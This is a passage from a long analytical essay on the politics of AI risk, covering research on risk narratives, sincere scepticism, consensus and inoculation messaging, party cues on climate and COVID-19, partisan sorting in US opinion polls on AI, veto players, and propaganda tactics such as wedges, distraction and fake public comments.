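*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, reading about catastrophic risks made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias, misinformation or job losses. They remained more worried about these immediate problems than about catastrophe. This is strong evidence about what ordinary readers think after seeing a headline, but it doesn't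 show how legislators divide their time.

The effect on laws is mixed. O'Sullivan notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI imposed its strictest requirements only on developers of the most powerful models. That is an odd result for companies trying to escape regulation, although a large developer might accept rules that burden smaller rivals more. He also acknowledges that the European Union's AI Act covers both present and future harms.

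A self-serving warning may still be true. A company that sells burglar alarms has a reason to exaggerate the number of burglaries, but the way to find out whether it has is to check police records. The company's interest is a reason to give less weight to what it says, but not to what independent researchers say. The same rule should apply to a company that expresses doubt about a risk.

### Why sincere doubt is different

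People can disagree about the danger of AI for ordinary reasons, so it would usually be a mistake to treat anyone who doubts it as a paid agent, even though the history of tobacco makes that suspicion tempting.

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions about AI's effects from interviews on a popular podcast. On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic and 106 pessimistic. The two sides disagreed mostly about what will happen and what causes what, and rarely about present facts.

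People can disagree about a risk without being paid to, as the views of the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy illustrate. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable, and they agree about what AI can do today. But LeCun expects development to be gradual and countermeasures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a system that modifies itself, and that there may be no second chance.

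The method covers only what people say, and a paid sceptic would presumably also offer forecasts and causal arguments, so the findings can't prove that anyone is sincere. They do show a real disagreement that can be explained without bad faith.

Even committed opponents of the sceptics accept this limit. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) classify sceptics' arguments by the mistakes they think the sceptics make, which assumes that the sceptics are wrong. Yet they write that they cannot in good faith say whether any sceptic has a hidden motive. They also separate people who deny any danger from those who accept some danger but question its size. Treating the two groups as one would make opposition to a warning seem more extreme than it is.

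Treating doubters as liars also makes agreement less informative. Suppose 70 of 100 experts believe in a danger and 30 doubt it. If 20 of the doubters keep quiet to protect their reputations, the public hears from 80 experts, of whom nearly 88 per cent believe in the danger. Anyone who discovers this will have reason to distrust the next consensus, even a genuine one. The doubters may also be right, and their silence would then keep everyone from finding out.

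Baum's second 2018 paper, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, proposes, among other measures, reputational penalties for people who spread misinformation about superintelligence. After 1964, false claims about tobacco could be judged against established facts, but claims about superintelligence often can't be, so the penalties could easily fall on people who honestly disagree.

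The tobacco and Exxon cases suggest a better test. Those companies looked dishonest because their public statements contradicted what their own experts told them. Evidence of such a contradiction, or of hidden payments or suppressed results, gives a critic good grounds for an accusation. Without such evidence, answering the argument is safer than accusing.

### What consensus messages and advance warnings achieve

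The same paper by Baum recommends preventing misinformation where possible, because false beliefs tend to linger even after people accept a correction. It also recommends telling people what experts agree on and warning them in advance about misleading claims. Researchers have tested both remedies, mostly on climate change.

The largest test of consensus messages is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Večkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). The researchers told some of their 10,527 participants that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. The message raised estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, enough to move an average person's estimate above those of about 68 per cent of people who had not seen it.

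Its effect on people's own beliefs about climate change was much smaller, between 0.06 and 0.10. An effect of 0.10 would move the average person from above 50 per cent of the others to above about 54 per cent. Worry rose by about 0.05, which could have been due to chance, and support for public action did not directly increase. Adding that 88 per cent of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis made no further difference.

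The message worked better on people who had underestimated the consensus, including many on the political right and many who distrusted climate scientists. So it did not seem to provoke a backlash. But it mostly corrected people's beliefs about how much scientists agree, and changed their beliefs about the danger only a little. A consensus message was also one of the 11 methods that failed to increase the number of trees in the experiment by Vlasceanu and colleagues.

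Opponents can also cancel the effect of a message about scientific consensus. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues, 2017) tested this on 2,167 Americans. Some participants saw a real petition purportedly signed by more than 31,000 American scientists who reject human-caused climate change. Others first received a general or detailed warning, which the researchers call an inoculation because it resembles a vaccine. The general warning was that some politically motivated groups use misleading tactics. The detailed warning added facts about the petition, such as that very few signatories had a background in climate science.

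| What participants saw | Change in their estimate of scientific agreement (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Consensus message | +20 |
| Petition | −9 |
| Consensus message and petition | about 0 |
| Consensus message, general warning and petition | +6.5 |
| Consensus message, detailed warning and petition | +13 |

The petition wiped out the benefit of the consensus message. A general warning preserved about a third of the benefit, and a detailed one preserved nearly two-thirds. But to write the detailed warning, the researchers had to know which misleading claim was coming.

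Teaching people to recognise misleading techniques avoids this problem. *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) tested short videos about techniques such as false choices, scapegoating and emotionally manipulative language. In a field study, YouTube showed some of the videos as advertisements. Viewers who answered a question within a day recognised the technique about 5 per cent more often than people who had not seen the video. The effect is small, but an advertisement can reach millions of people cheaply.

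These remedies apply differently to AI. Experts do not agree that AI will probably cause a catastrophe, so a campaigner citing a consensus could accurately report only the milder concern that most experts in the 2025 survey shared. Warnings about misleading techniques do not depend on how large the danger is. A video about selective evidence would help viewers judge both a company that publicises only reassuring studies and a campaign group that publicises only alarming ones.

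Such warnings could still do harm if they make people suspicious of everything. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed studies of online games that teach players how misinformation works, and found that players became more likely to call any item false, whether or not it was. If advance warnings about AI had the same effect, they would make people more suspicious of accurate warnings as well as of attempts to manufacture doubt.

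## How a danger becomes a party question

Most people cannot check for themselves whether the planet is warming or an AI system is dangerous, so they have to decide whom to believe. In the United States, many believe their party. A party that doubts a threat can therefore help opponents of a measure more than hired experts can, because it may persuade nearly half the country. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, and neither party usually has that many, so passing them usually takes votes from both.

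### From leaders to supporters

A party cue is a signal from a party's leaders or media that shows supporters where their side stands. In 2015 Republican senator James Inhofe gave one when he threw a snowball in the Senate to mock the idea of global warming. Cues can turn a danger into a party question in four steps.

1. Leaders take opposed positions. Their donors or voters may have different interests, or one side may simply object to whatever the other proposes.
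2. Media report the conflict. A quarrel between two parties is news, and politicians are easier to quote than scientific papers.
3. Attentive supporters follow. In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller argued that people who follow the news closely move towards one another when leaders agree and apart when leaders disagree, because they are the ones who hear the cues.
4. The belief comes to mark membership. A supporter who then expresses the other side's view may lose friends, and a politician may lose her seat. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman who had called for a tax on carbon, lost his party's primary in 2010, partly for that reason.

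A party's endorsement can outweigh the content of a policy. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed students either a generous or a harsh welfare plan and told some of them which party supported it. Liberal students backed the harsh plan if they thought Democrats did, and conservative students backed the generous one if they thought Republicans did. Most of them denied that the party's position had influenced them.

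A voter who shares her party's values can reasonably follow its cues, since trusting its judgement can save her a lot of time. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes cues as shortcuts that people are especially likely to take on subjects like climate change, where few of them understand the science. But a voter who uses the shortcut can't easily tell when her party has got the facts wrong.

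### American opinion on climate change

Climate change did not begin as a party question. George H. W. Bush, a Republican, promised action on the greenhouse effect when he ran for president in 1988. Gallup later asked Americans whether the effects of global warming had already begun, and the Pew Research Center asked whether climate change was a major threat to the country.

| Year and question | Democrats | Republicans |
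|---|---|---|
| 1997, effects have begun (Gallup) | about half | about half |
| 2008, effects have begun (Gallup) | 76% | about 42% |
| 2013, major threat (Pew) | 58% | 22% |
| 2022, major threat (Pew) | 78% | 23% |

The share of Democrats who saw a major threat rose by 20 percentage points between 2013 and 2022, while the Republican share was almost the same in both years.

The split was already starting in the autumn of 1997, when President Clinton campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, a treaty to limit emissions. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign. Average opinion hardly changed, but Democrats and Republicans moved apart.

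Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that Republicans became more doubtful about climate change largely because they kept hearing about the danger from Democrats, whom they opposed. They found less evidence that conservative politicians and industry-funded groups had taught Republicans to doubt it. They combined nearly 200 polls into measures of climate scepticism, by year from 1986 and by quarter from 2001 to 2014, and used software to count the party cues in news coverage. Cues from both parties' leaders were associated with changes in scepticism, but the link was clearest for cues from Democrats. Their experiment with party cues on 3,000 Americans also supported this explanation.

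The Breakthrough Institute makes a similar argument and adds that mainstream conservative media coverage of the climate was much more mixed than people usually suppose. After all, the best-known voice on the subject was Al Gore, the Democratic presidential candidate in 2000.

The polls and news counts can't fully separate the effect of who was speaking from the effect of what they said. Democrats tend to talk most about the climate when they are proposing a carbon price or a treaty, so some Republicans may have been reacting to the policy rather than to the Democrats proposing it, as in the experiments on solution aversion. The finding also doesn't rule out a role for the organised doubters, whose material was available to any Republican looking for a reason to disagree with Gore.

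Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, tested whether conservatives would doubt climate change even without cues because they distrust science generally. Scientists agree on both global warming and evolution, but politicians rarely discuss evolution. Conservatives who took in more political news were more likely to doubt global warming, but news made no difference to their beliefs about evolution. In comparisons across periods and countries, and in an experiment, doubt about warming also depended on how common the cues were. Zaller's account predicts this pattern, and a general distrust of science would not explain it.

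A party split can make even a successful law fragile. In 2022 Democrats used special budget rules to pass large subsidies for clean energy without any Republican votes. Republicans cut many of the subsidies in 2025.

### What phones and television audiences revealed about COVID-19

COVID-19 provides better evidence on party cues than climate change does, because the danger was new and researchers could measure what people did as well as what they said.

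In *Polarization and Public Health* (2020), the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues used smartphone location data to compare American counties. People in more Republican counties cut back less on visits to shops and other places, even after the economists adjusted for local rules, population density, and cases and deaths. In a survey, Republicans also reported less distancing than Democrats and expected the pandemic to be less severe. In a similar study, Anton Gollwitzer and colleagues found that between March and May 2020, counties that had voted for Donald Trump in 2016 distanced 14 per cent less than counties that had voted for Hillary Clinton.

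These adjustments can't prove that cues caused the gap. For example, Republican counties may have had more jobs that people couldn't do from home, or more people who disliked being told what to do.

Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues reduced this problem in *Misinformation During a Pandemic* (2020) by comparing two audiences on the same political side. Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity hosted consecutive evening programmes on Fox News, a conservative channel. Carlson warned viewers about the virus from early February, while Hannity dismissed the danger at first and changed his tone only gradually. In a survey of older Fox viewers, Hannity's viewers changed their habits about five days later than other viewers, and Carlson's about three days earlier.

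Viewers choose what to watch, so cautious people might have preferred Carlson in the first place. The economists therefore used differences in sunset times between counties. People watch more television after dark, so Hannity's slot had a larger potential audience in some counties than in others, for reasons unrelated to how cautious the people there were.

Both methods linked Hannity's programme to more illness. In mid-March 2020, a county where his audience relative to Carlson's was one standard deviation above average, which would put it in about the top sixth, had about 30 per cent more cases than the average county. Two weeks later, it had over 20 per cent more deaths. The gap in cases began to narrow after Hannity took the virus more seriously.

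Andrey Simonov and colleagues measured the effect of the whole channel in *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News* (2020). Viewers flicking through channels tend to stop at low numbers, so Fox News gets a larger audience where the local cable company happens to have given it a low number. Using only this extra audience, they estimated that 10 per cent more viewing lowered the share of people who stayed at home by 1.3 percentage points.

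According to the working paper, its estimate implies that Fox persuaded between a third and a half of the viewers who would otherwise have stayed at home. An earlier study of the channel's effect on elections found that Fox had persuaded between 3 and 28 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on the measure of its audience. People may be easier to persuade about a new danger than about a party they have known all their lives, but such a high figure is also a reason to treat the estimate as rough. The direction of the effect is more certain because two quite different methods give the same direction.

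Later in the pandemic, leaders found it harder to reverse a cue than to give one. The Trump administration had funded much of the vaccines' development and took credit for them. But by late 2021, about nine in ten Democrats said they had been vaccinated, compared with about six in ten Republicans. When Trump recommended the vaccines at a rally in Alabama that August, part of the crowd booed him.

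### Whether partisans protect an identity or trust different sources

The legal scholar Dan Kahan thinks people often reason in ways that protect their standing in a group. One person's opinion on climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but it can greatly affect how her neighbours treat her. A barber in a conservative town, for example, could lose customers by urging them to support a carbon tax. It may therefore be sensible for each person to believe what her group believes, even though everyone suffers if the groups are wrong. This is another collective action problem, in which people fail to contribute accurate opinions.

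Kahan argues that knowledge won't necessarily lead people to agree, because clever people are better at finding reasons to believe what suits them. In a 2012 study of 1,540 American adults, he and his colleagues found that people who scored higher on science and mathematics were, if anything, slightly less worried about climate change on average. They were also more divided along cultural lines than people with low scores.

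James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in 2019 that much of this evidence has another explanation. People may want the truth but disagree about which sources to trust, and the best-informed people will have learned the most from the sources they trust. They would then be the most divided, even if none of them cared what other people thought of them.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose Anna and Ben each put the chance that a danger is real at 50 per cent, then hear a Democratic senator warn about it. Anna thinks the senator would give this warning nine times in ten if the danger were real and one time in ten if it were not, so she should raise her estimate to 90 per cent. Ben suspects that the senator wants new regulations and would give the warning nine times in ten either way, so he should stay at 50 per cent. If he instead thinks she exaggerates most when she has no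 real case, and would give the warning six times in ten if the danger were real but nine times in ten if it were not, he should drop to 40 per cent. That drop matches the backlash that Merkley and Stecula describe, even though Ben reasons correctly from what he believes about the senator.

Some evidence favours the account based on trust. Hannity's and Carlson's viewers belonged to much the same political group, so loyalty gave them little reason to respond differently to the virus, but they had heard different things about it. In the 27-country test of consensus messages, people on the right who had underestimated scientific agreement corrected their estimates instead of defending them. Guy Grossman and colleagues found in 2020 that people in Democratic counties stayed at home more when a Republican governor recommended it than when a Democratic one did. Loyal partisans would do the reverse,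 but people who assume that Republican governors dislike restrictions have good reason to think that one who recommends them must be seriously worried.

The identity account better explains why the crowd booed Trump, since its members trusted him. It also explains why the students in Cohen's study accepted plans that went against their own politics, though they might have assumed that their party knew something they didn't.

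Some partisans may not hold the beliefs they express. In a 2015 study, John Bullock and colleagues paid Americans small sums for correct answers to factual questions about politics, and the gap between the parties shrank by more than half. People had apparently been giving some answers to show support for their party. This can't explain the COVID-19 results, which concern whether people stayed at home rather than how they answered survey questions.

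Both accounts probably explain part of the problem, and trust seems to matter most while a danger is new. At that stage, a warning from a trusted member of each party can still help the parties agree. Once a belief has become a sign of party loyalty, even the party's own leader may struggle to change it.

### How the parties changed places on AI

Every year since 2021, Pew has asked Americans how they feel about the growing use of AI in daily life. Pew Research Center (2026) reports the share who were more concerned than excited:

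| Year | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| 2022 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| 2023 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| 2024 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| 2025 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| 2026 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

In 2021, Republicans were more worried than Democrats by 14 points, but Democrats are now more worried by 7. The gap is half what it was five years ago, though the two parties' levels of worry have moved in opposite directions since 2023.

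Nearly all of that movement came from the most ideological supporters of each party. Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans, while moderates in both parties hardly changed. Strongly ideological people usually follow politics more closely, so this resembles the third step, in which attentive supporters move first. The share of Democrats who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years also rose, from 58 per cent in 2024 to 75 per cent in 2026, while the Republican share went from 70 to 68 per cent.

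The timing only partly fits an explanation based on cues. President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and promoted AI as a national priority, which gave Republicans a reason to like it and Democrats a reason not to. But Republican concern had already fallen four points between 2023 and 2024, while Joe Biden was president.

Attitudes to AI companies have divided in a similar way. In an annual poll of corporate reputations, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, but 12 points higher in 2026 (The Washington Times, 2026). Nvidia and Meta have also become relatively more popular with Republicans. Anthropic, which the poll covered for the first time, had a gap of 1 point.

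A gap between parties can come from polarisation, in which people's opinions move further apart, or from sorting, in which the country's overall mix of opinions stays the same but each opinion becomes concentrated in one party. For example, two parties might each have 50 members, half of them worried about AI. If ten worried members of the first party swap places with ten unworried members of the second, the worried share becomes 30 per cent in the first and 70 per cent in the second, although nobody has changed their mind about AI.

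Views on AI appear to have sorted by party since 2023. In Pew's surveys, concern stood at 52 per cent of all adults in both 2023 and 2026, but it rose by ten points among Democrats and fell by ten among Republicans. Few people probably changed party because of AI. It is more likely that some Democrats became more concerned and some Republicans became less concerned.

The question is about AI in daily life, not catastrophe. Its wording also affects the answers. In *More Americans are negative than positive about AI*, Roser (2026) compares five surveys and notes that many people choose a middle option when there is one, as 37 per cent did in Pew's latest survey. All five still found more negative views than positive ones.

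### Shared aims and disputed means

Majorities of both parties usually give the same answer to questions about safety and regulation, but the gap between the parties varies widely. In April 2025, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) found that 60 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity, and that 66 and 54 per cent wanted strict regulation. They report that party had no significant effect on support for regulation after they adjusted for other characteristics. But these included ideology, which overlaps so much with party that adjusting for it may remove most of the difference between the parties.

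The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys taken a few months apart, mostly of the same people. In the first, 77 per cent of Democrats and 53 per cent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. That 24-point gap is much larger than ScienceBlog suggested when it described the parties as roughly equal. By the summer the figures were 80 and 58 per cent. The overall rise could be due to chance, but the surveys showed no sign that Republicans were turning against regulation.

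Three more polls help show where the parties agree. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News survey of 1,002 registered voters in May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a late September survey of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre run with the Associated Press. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (YouGov, 2026) covers another September poll.

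| Opinion | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules should protect the public before promoting innovation | 83% | 77% | Balara |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| The risks of AI are very serious | 53% | 29% | YouGov |
| The United States should coordinate with other countries on AI rules | about 60% | about 40% | Balara |

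The parties agree most on general aims. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey, with similar shares in both parties, said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But hardly anyone would say that AI should escape human control, and supporting the general aim doesn't commit a person to any particular law.

Agreement weakens when a question involves a trade-off or a rival. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reports that Republicans in the same survey gave more weight to economic growth and to competing with countries such as China, while Democrats gave more to limiting environmental harm. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, reports a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but they were split on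 whether the country should slow down to reduce that risk if it might fall behind as a result. Trump's voters were especially keen to keep the lead.

Someone who wants to stay ahead of China can still believe in the danger. She may expect China to carry on regardless, in which case an American slowdown would give up the lead without making anyone much safer. She accepts the first link in the argument described earlier but not the third, that others will act. Evidence that China would keep its side of a bargain might change her mind, but telling her more about the danger won't help much.

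The parties also disagree about whom to trust to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (2025) found that 54 per cent of Republicans but only 36 per cent of Democrats trusted the United States to do so effectively. For the European Union, the figures were 33 and 54 per cent. Part of these differences must reflect who was president when Pew asked, and the figures for the United States might well reverse under a Democrat. Large majorities of both parties distrusted China.

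For now, voters don't clearly trust either party more on AI. In mid-September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll on which party would handle AI better. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* reported a significant Democratic advantage. In the AP-NORC survey, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusted the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusted neither. By contrast, Democrats and Republicans were 55 points apart in 2022 on whether climate change was a major threat.

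Public opinion on data centres, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs, shows that politicians' cues have limited influence. Trump strongly supported building them, yet between Annenberg's two surveys, opposition to new ones nearby rose from 39 to 54 per cent among Republicans and from 57 to 69 per cent among Democrats. People can judge noise and electricity bills for themselves. Voters seem to have influenced some of the leaders, since Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) says that many Republican candidates distanced themselves from unrestricted construction before the November election. Voters have no comparable experience of a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet, so cues are likely to matter more for the risk of extinction than for data centres.

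On this evidence, American opinion on AI is starting to sort by party. Most people in both parties want safeguards, and they differ more over how urgent the risk is, whether to work with other countries and what to give up. "Polarisation" would overstate the division, but the 24-point gap on whether the risks are very serious matters because it concerns the danger itself. No pollster has yet asked people in both parties the same question about catastrophic risk over several years, so nobody can say whether that gap is growing.

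No national survey since the November election seems to compare the parties on AI, but some Democratic politicians already have a reason to make it a party question. South Korea's Segye Ilbo (2026) reports a poll of 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six states, which ended on 3 November. Eighty-eight per cent wanted the next Democratic presidential nominee to promise a comprehensive AI law in the first year. A group that campaigns for AI regulation hosted the event where Democratic officials discussed the results, so it had an interest in promoting them. Even so, the results would tempt an ambitious Democrat to make AI safety her own cause. If Merkley and Stecula are right about climate change and the same applies to AI, she could lose Republican voters who currently agree with her.

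## How propaganda divides the parties whose agreement is needed

Most American voters may want safeguards on AI, but a law also needs the consent of particular people, such as 60 senators and a president. Opponents can therefore look for one participant whose consent is essential and turn that participant against the law or its other supporters, without having to change the whole country's mind.

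### Whose agreement counts

In *Decision Making in Political Systems* (1995), the political scientist George Tsebelis defines veto players as people or groups who must agree before the status quo can change. They can be institutional, like a president or a second chamber of parliament, or partisan, like the parties in a coalition government.

Tsebelis's later book *Veto Players* argues that policy becomes harder to change when there are more veto players or their views are further apart. A propagandist may be able to push the views of two existing veto players further apart, though he can't easily add a new one, such as another chamber of parliament.

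Majority public support may do little to overcome this division. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 survey questions about proposed policies, asked between 1981 and 2002, with what the American government then did. After they adjusted for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, the average citizen's views had almost no effect on what the government did.

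Critics replied that the data can't support such a strong conclusion. In 2017 Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien pointed out that middle-income and affluent Americans agreed on about nine-tenths of these policies. That makes it hard to tell which group the government listened to. On the 185 policies where the two groups disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 per cent of the time and the middle 47 per cent.

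Another of Gilens and Page's findings does not have this problem. Even when about 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time. We would expect this if several veto players each had a chance to stop it.

### Consent abroad and at home

In 1988 the political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game, in which a leader bargains with foreign governments and also with the people at home who must approve the result. He used the term "win-set" for the range of deals that a country's people at home would accept. A treaty is possible only if the countries' win-sets overlap.

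Suppose two countries are negotiating a limit on AI that inspectors would enforce. One country's parliament insists on at least ten inspections a year, and the other country's generals will allow at most fifteen. Any number from ten to fifteen would satisfy both. If someone convinces the generals that the inspectors will be spies, and the generals lower their maximum to eight, no deal is possible, even if everyone still believes just as firmly in the danger from AI.

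The Kyoto Protocol failed in the United States at this second level. A few months before the negotiators met in 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 that the country should not sign a climate treaty that exempted developing countries from new limits or seriously harmed the American economy. The protocol did exempt developing countries. President Clinton's government signed it, but he never submitted it to the Senate, where it needed 67 votes.

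Opposition at home can also help a leader win concessions, because he can tell foreign governments that his parliament would never accept less. Those governments then have to guess whether the opposition is as strong as he claims.

### Why one participant can be enough

Suppose a measure needs the consent of five veto players who decide independently. The probability that all five agree is the product of their individual probabilities.

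| How likely each of the five is to agree | Chance that all agree |
|---|---|
| Each 90% | 59% |
| Each 78% | 29% |
| Four at 90%, one at 30% | 20% |
| Four certain, one at 30% | 30% |

In the second and third rows, an opponent has removed the same total of 60 percentage points, but he does more damage by taking them all from one participant than by taking 12 from each. In the last row, the measure's supporters have then made the other four certain to agree, yet its chances rise only from 20 to 30 per cent, so they have to win back the doubter.

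Real veto players don't decide independently. If they tend to agree or refuse together, the 59 per cent chance that all of them agree could be as high as 90 per cent. But if one participant has only a 30 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all of them agree can't exceed 30 per cent. One refusal can also cause others. For example, a government may withdraw from a treaty because its rival has.

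The effect also depends on how many parties must agree. If any four of the five were enough, and each had a 90 per cent chance of agreeing, the measure would have a 92 per cent chance of passing. Turning one party against it would lower that only to 74 per cent. A measure is most vulnerable to this tactic when nobody can replace the party that leaves, as with the United States or China in a worldwide halt to advanced AI.

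### Setting partners against each other

A wedge is a dispute, real or promoted, that splits people who would otherwise act together. The Soviet Union's security service, the KGB, used one in its campaign about the origin of AIDS. In 1983 a pro-Soviet newspaper in India printed an anonymous letter claiming that American military scientists had created the disease. A Soviet weekly revived the story in 1985, and by 1987 it had appeared in more than 80 countries.

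Some versions of the story claimed that American soldiers were spreading AIDS around their bases abroad. The historian Thomas Boghardt, who reconstructed the campaign in 2009, concluded that one of its aims was to create tension between the United States and the countries that hosted those bases. In 1992 the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service acknowledged that the KGB had been involved.

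The campaign also hindered joint action against a real danger. American officials refused to work with the Soviet Union on AIDS research while the campaign continued, and Soviet scientists publicly disowned the stories in late 1987.

It is much less clear how many people the campaign persuaded. Some Americans already suspected that their government had made the virus, and they had reasons for their distrust. In the Tuskegee study, for example, health officials had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades.

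Propagandists can also support both sides of a quarrel. In May 2016 Russian operatives used two fake Facebook groups to draw crowds to an Islamic centre in Houston, one to protest against it and the other to defend it. A hidden sponsor who helps both sides probably wants the conflict itself. But the people who turned up were real and did disagree, so evidence that someone has promoted a dispute doesn't show that the people in it are insincere.

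### Changing the subject

Some propaganda contains no argument. Journalists and many scholars used to think the Chinese government hired people to defend it in online debates. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction*, King, Pan and Roberts (2017) tested this belief using leaked emails from the propaganda office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people.

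The emails contained 43,757 posts by people who wrote on the government's behalf while posing as ordinary citizens. The writers hardly ever argued with critics. Most posts praised China, its revolutionary heroes or life in general, and many came in bursts around events when officials might have feared protests.

The researchers then looked for similar accounts across the country and asked the owners, in a friendly message, whether they had experience of guiding public opinion online. Fifty-nine per cent said yes. So did 57 per cent of the known government posters in Zhanggong, but only 19 per cent of a sample of other users. This is good evidence that they had found the right accounts.

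Their estimate that the government fabricates 448 million posts a year is less reliable. They scaled it up from one district and used two different counts of the internet users in its province. Using one count throughout would give about 330 million.

King and colleagues connect these posts with China's censorship, which allows a lot of criticism but stops discussions that could bring people onto the streets. They distinguish common knowledge of grievances from common knowledge that people may act together. Everyone already knows that others have complaints, so one more complaint changes little, but news that a crowd is gathering could start a cascade like those Kuran described.

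The researchers inferred the purpose of the posts from their content and timing, and could not measure whether the posts distracted anyone. If distraction does work, opponents of a safety law could fill the week before a vote or a march with news about something else instead of answering warnings about the danger.

### Invented public opinion

When officials ask the public for its views, campaigners have a reason to submit fake ones. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, considered repealing its net-neutrality rules. The rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites, or charging companies more for faster delivery. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake.

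Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021) describes how both sides produced fake comments. Broadband for America, a group that represents large internet providers, paid $4.2 million for a campaign that generated 8.5 million comments. The group hired firms to recruit supporters with rewards such as gift cards, but the firms instead submitted comments in the names of real people who had not agreed to them.

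On the other side, a 19-year-old student used software to submit 7.7 million comments supporting the rules under false names. Investigators couldn't trace another 1.6 million fake comments on that side.

The industry's campaign also sent half a million fake letters to Congress (Arbel, 2021, in *New York Attorney General*). According to internal documents, the aim was to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud, but they criticised the organisers for ignoring warning signs and hiding the industry's role.

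In the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *18 Attorneys General Cite Huge Amount of Fake Comments*, the attorneys general of 18 states asked the FCC to postpone its decision on repealing net neutrality rules until someone had investigated the fake comments. The FCC voted for repeal the next day.

The fake comments probably didn't decide the vote, since the commission's three Republicans outvoted its two Democrats, as most people had expected. But the fakes made it harder to see what the public thought. In 2018 Ryan Singel, a researcher at Stanford, examined about 800,000 comments that were not copies or form letters and found that 99.7 per cent opposed the repeal. The fakes were split almost equally between the two sides. People who write their own comments aren't typical of the public, but an official who looked only at the totals would have missed how one-sided the genuine response was.

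### Why people who expect propaganda can still fall for it

*Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) shows why people who know that governments exaggerate may still be vulnerable to their propaganda. In its model, citizens can overthrow a regime only if enough of them join an uprising, and each has imperfect information about how strong the regime is. The regime can spend resources to look stronger, and the citizens know this and allow for it.

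A simplified example shows how pretence can still work. Suppose half of all regimes are fragile and half are solid, and a citizen will join an uprising only if she is more than 60 per cent sure that hers is fragile. If regimes couldn't pretend, citizens would overthrow all the fragile ones.

Now suppose every fragile regime can put on military parades as impressive as a solid regime's. A citizen who sees a parade learns nothing from it, so she still thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that her regime is fragile. She believes nothing false, but she is no longer sure enough to act. Everyone else reasons the same way, so the fragile regimes survive.

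Fewer fragile regimes can pretend to be strong when the parades are expensive. If only a quarter can afford them, citizens will recognize that the other three-quarters are fragile and overthrow them.

In the single equilibrium of Edmond's full model, a regime can become harder to overthrow if the number of information sources stays the same but each becomes clearer, because people rely more on sources that the regime has manipulated. If the number of sources grows and manipulating them costs more as a result, the regime becomes easier to overthrow, unless it can manipulate many sources for little more than it costs to manipulate a few. A regime can reach millions of people by giving one order to a state broadcaster, while bribing ten thousand bloggers is slow and expensive. AI that can write in ten thousand different voices might reduce that difference, though this goes beyond the model.

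The model leaves out an opposition leader who could answer the regime, whereas both sides in a dispute over AI rules can speak. It still shows how a campaign can weaken a coalition without disputing the danger. If the campaign makes a law look likely to fail, supporters who fear AI as much as ever may decide that helping isn't worth the effort.

### Divisions among people who worry about AI

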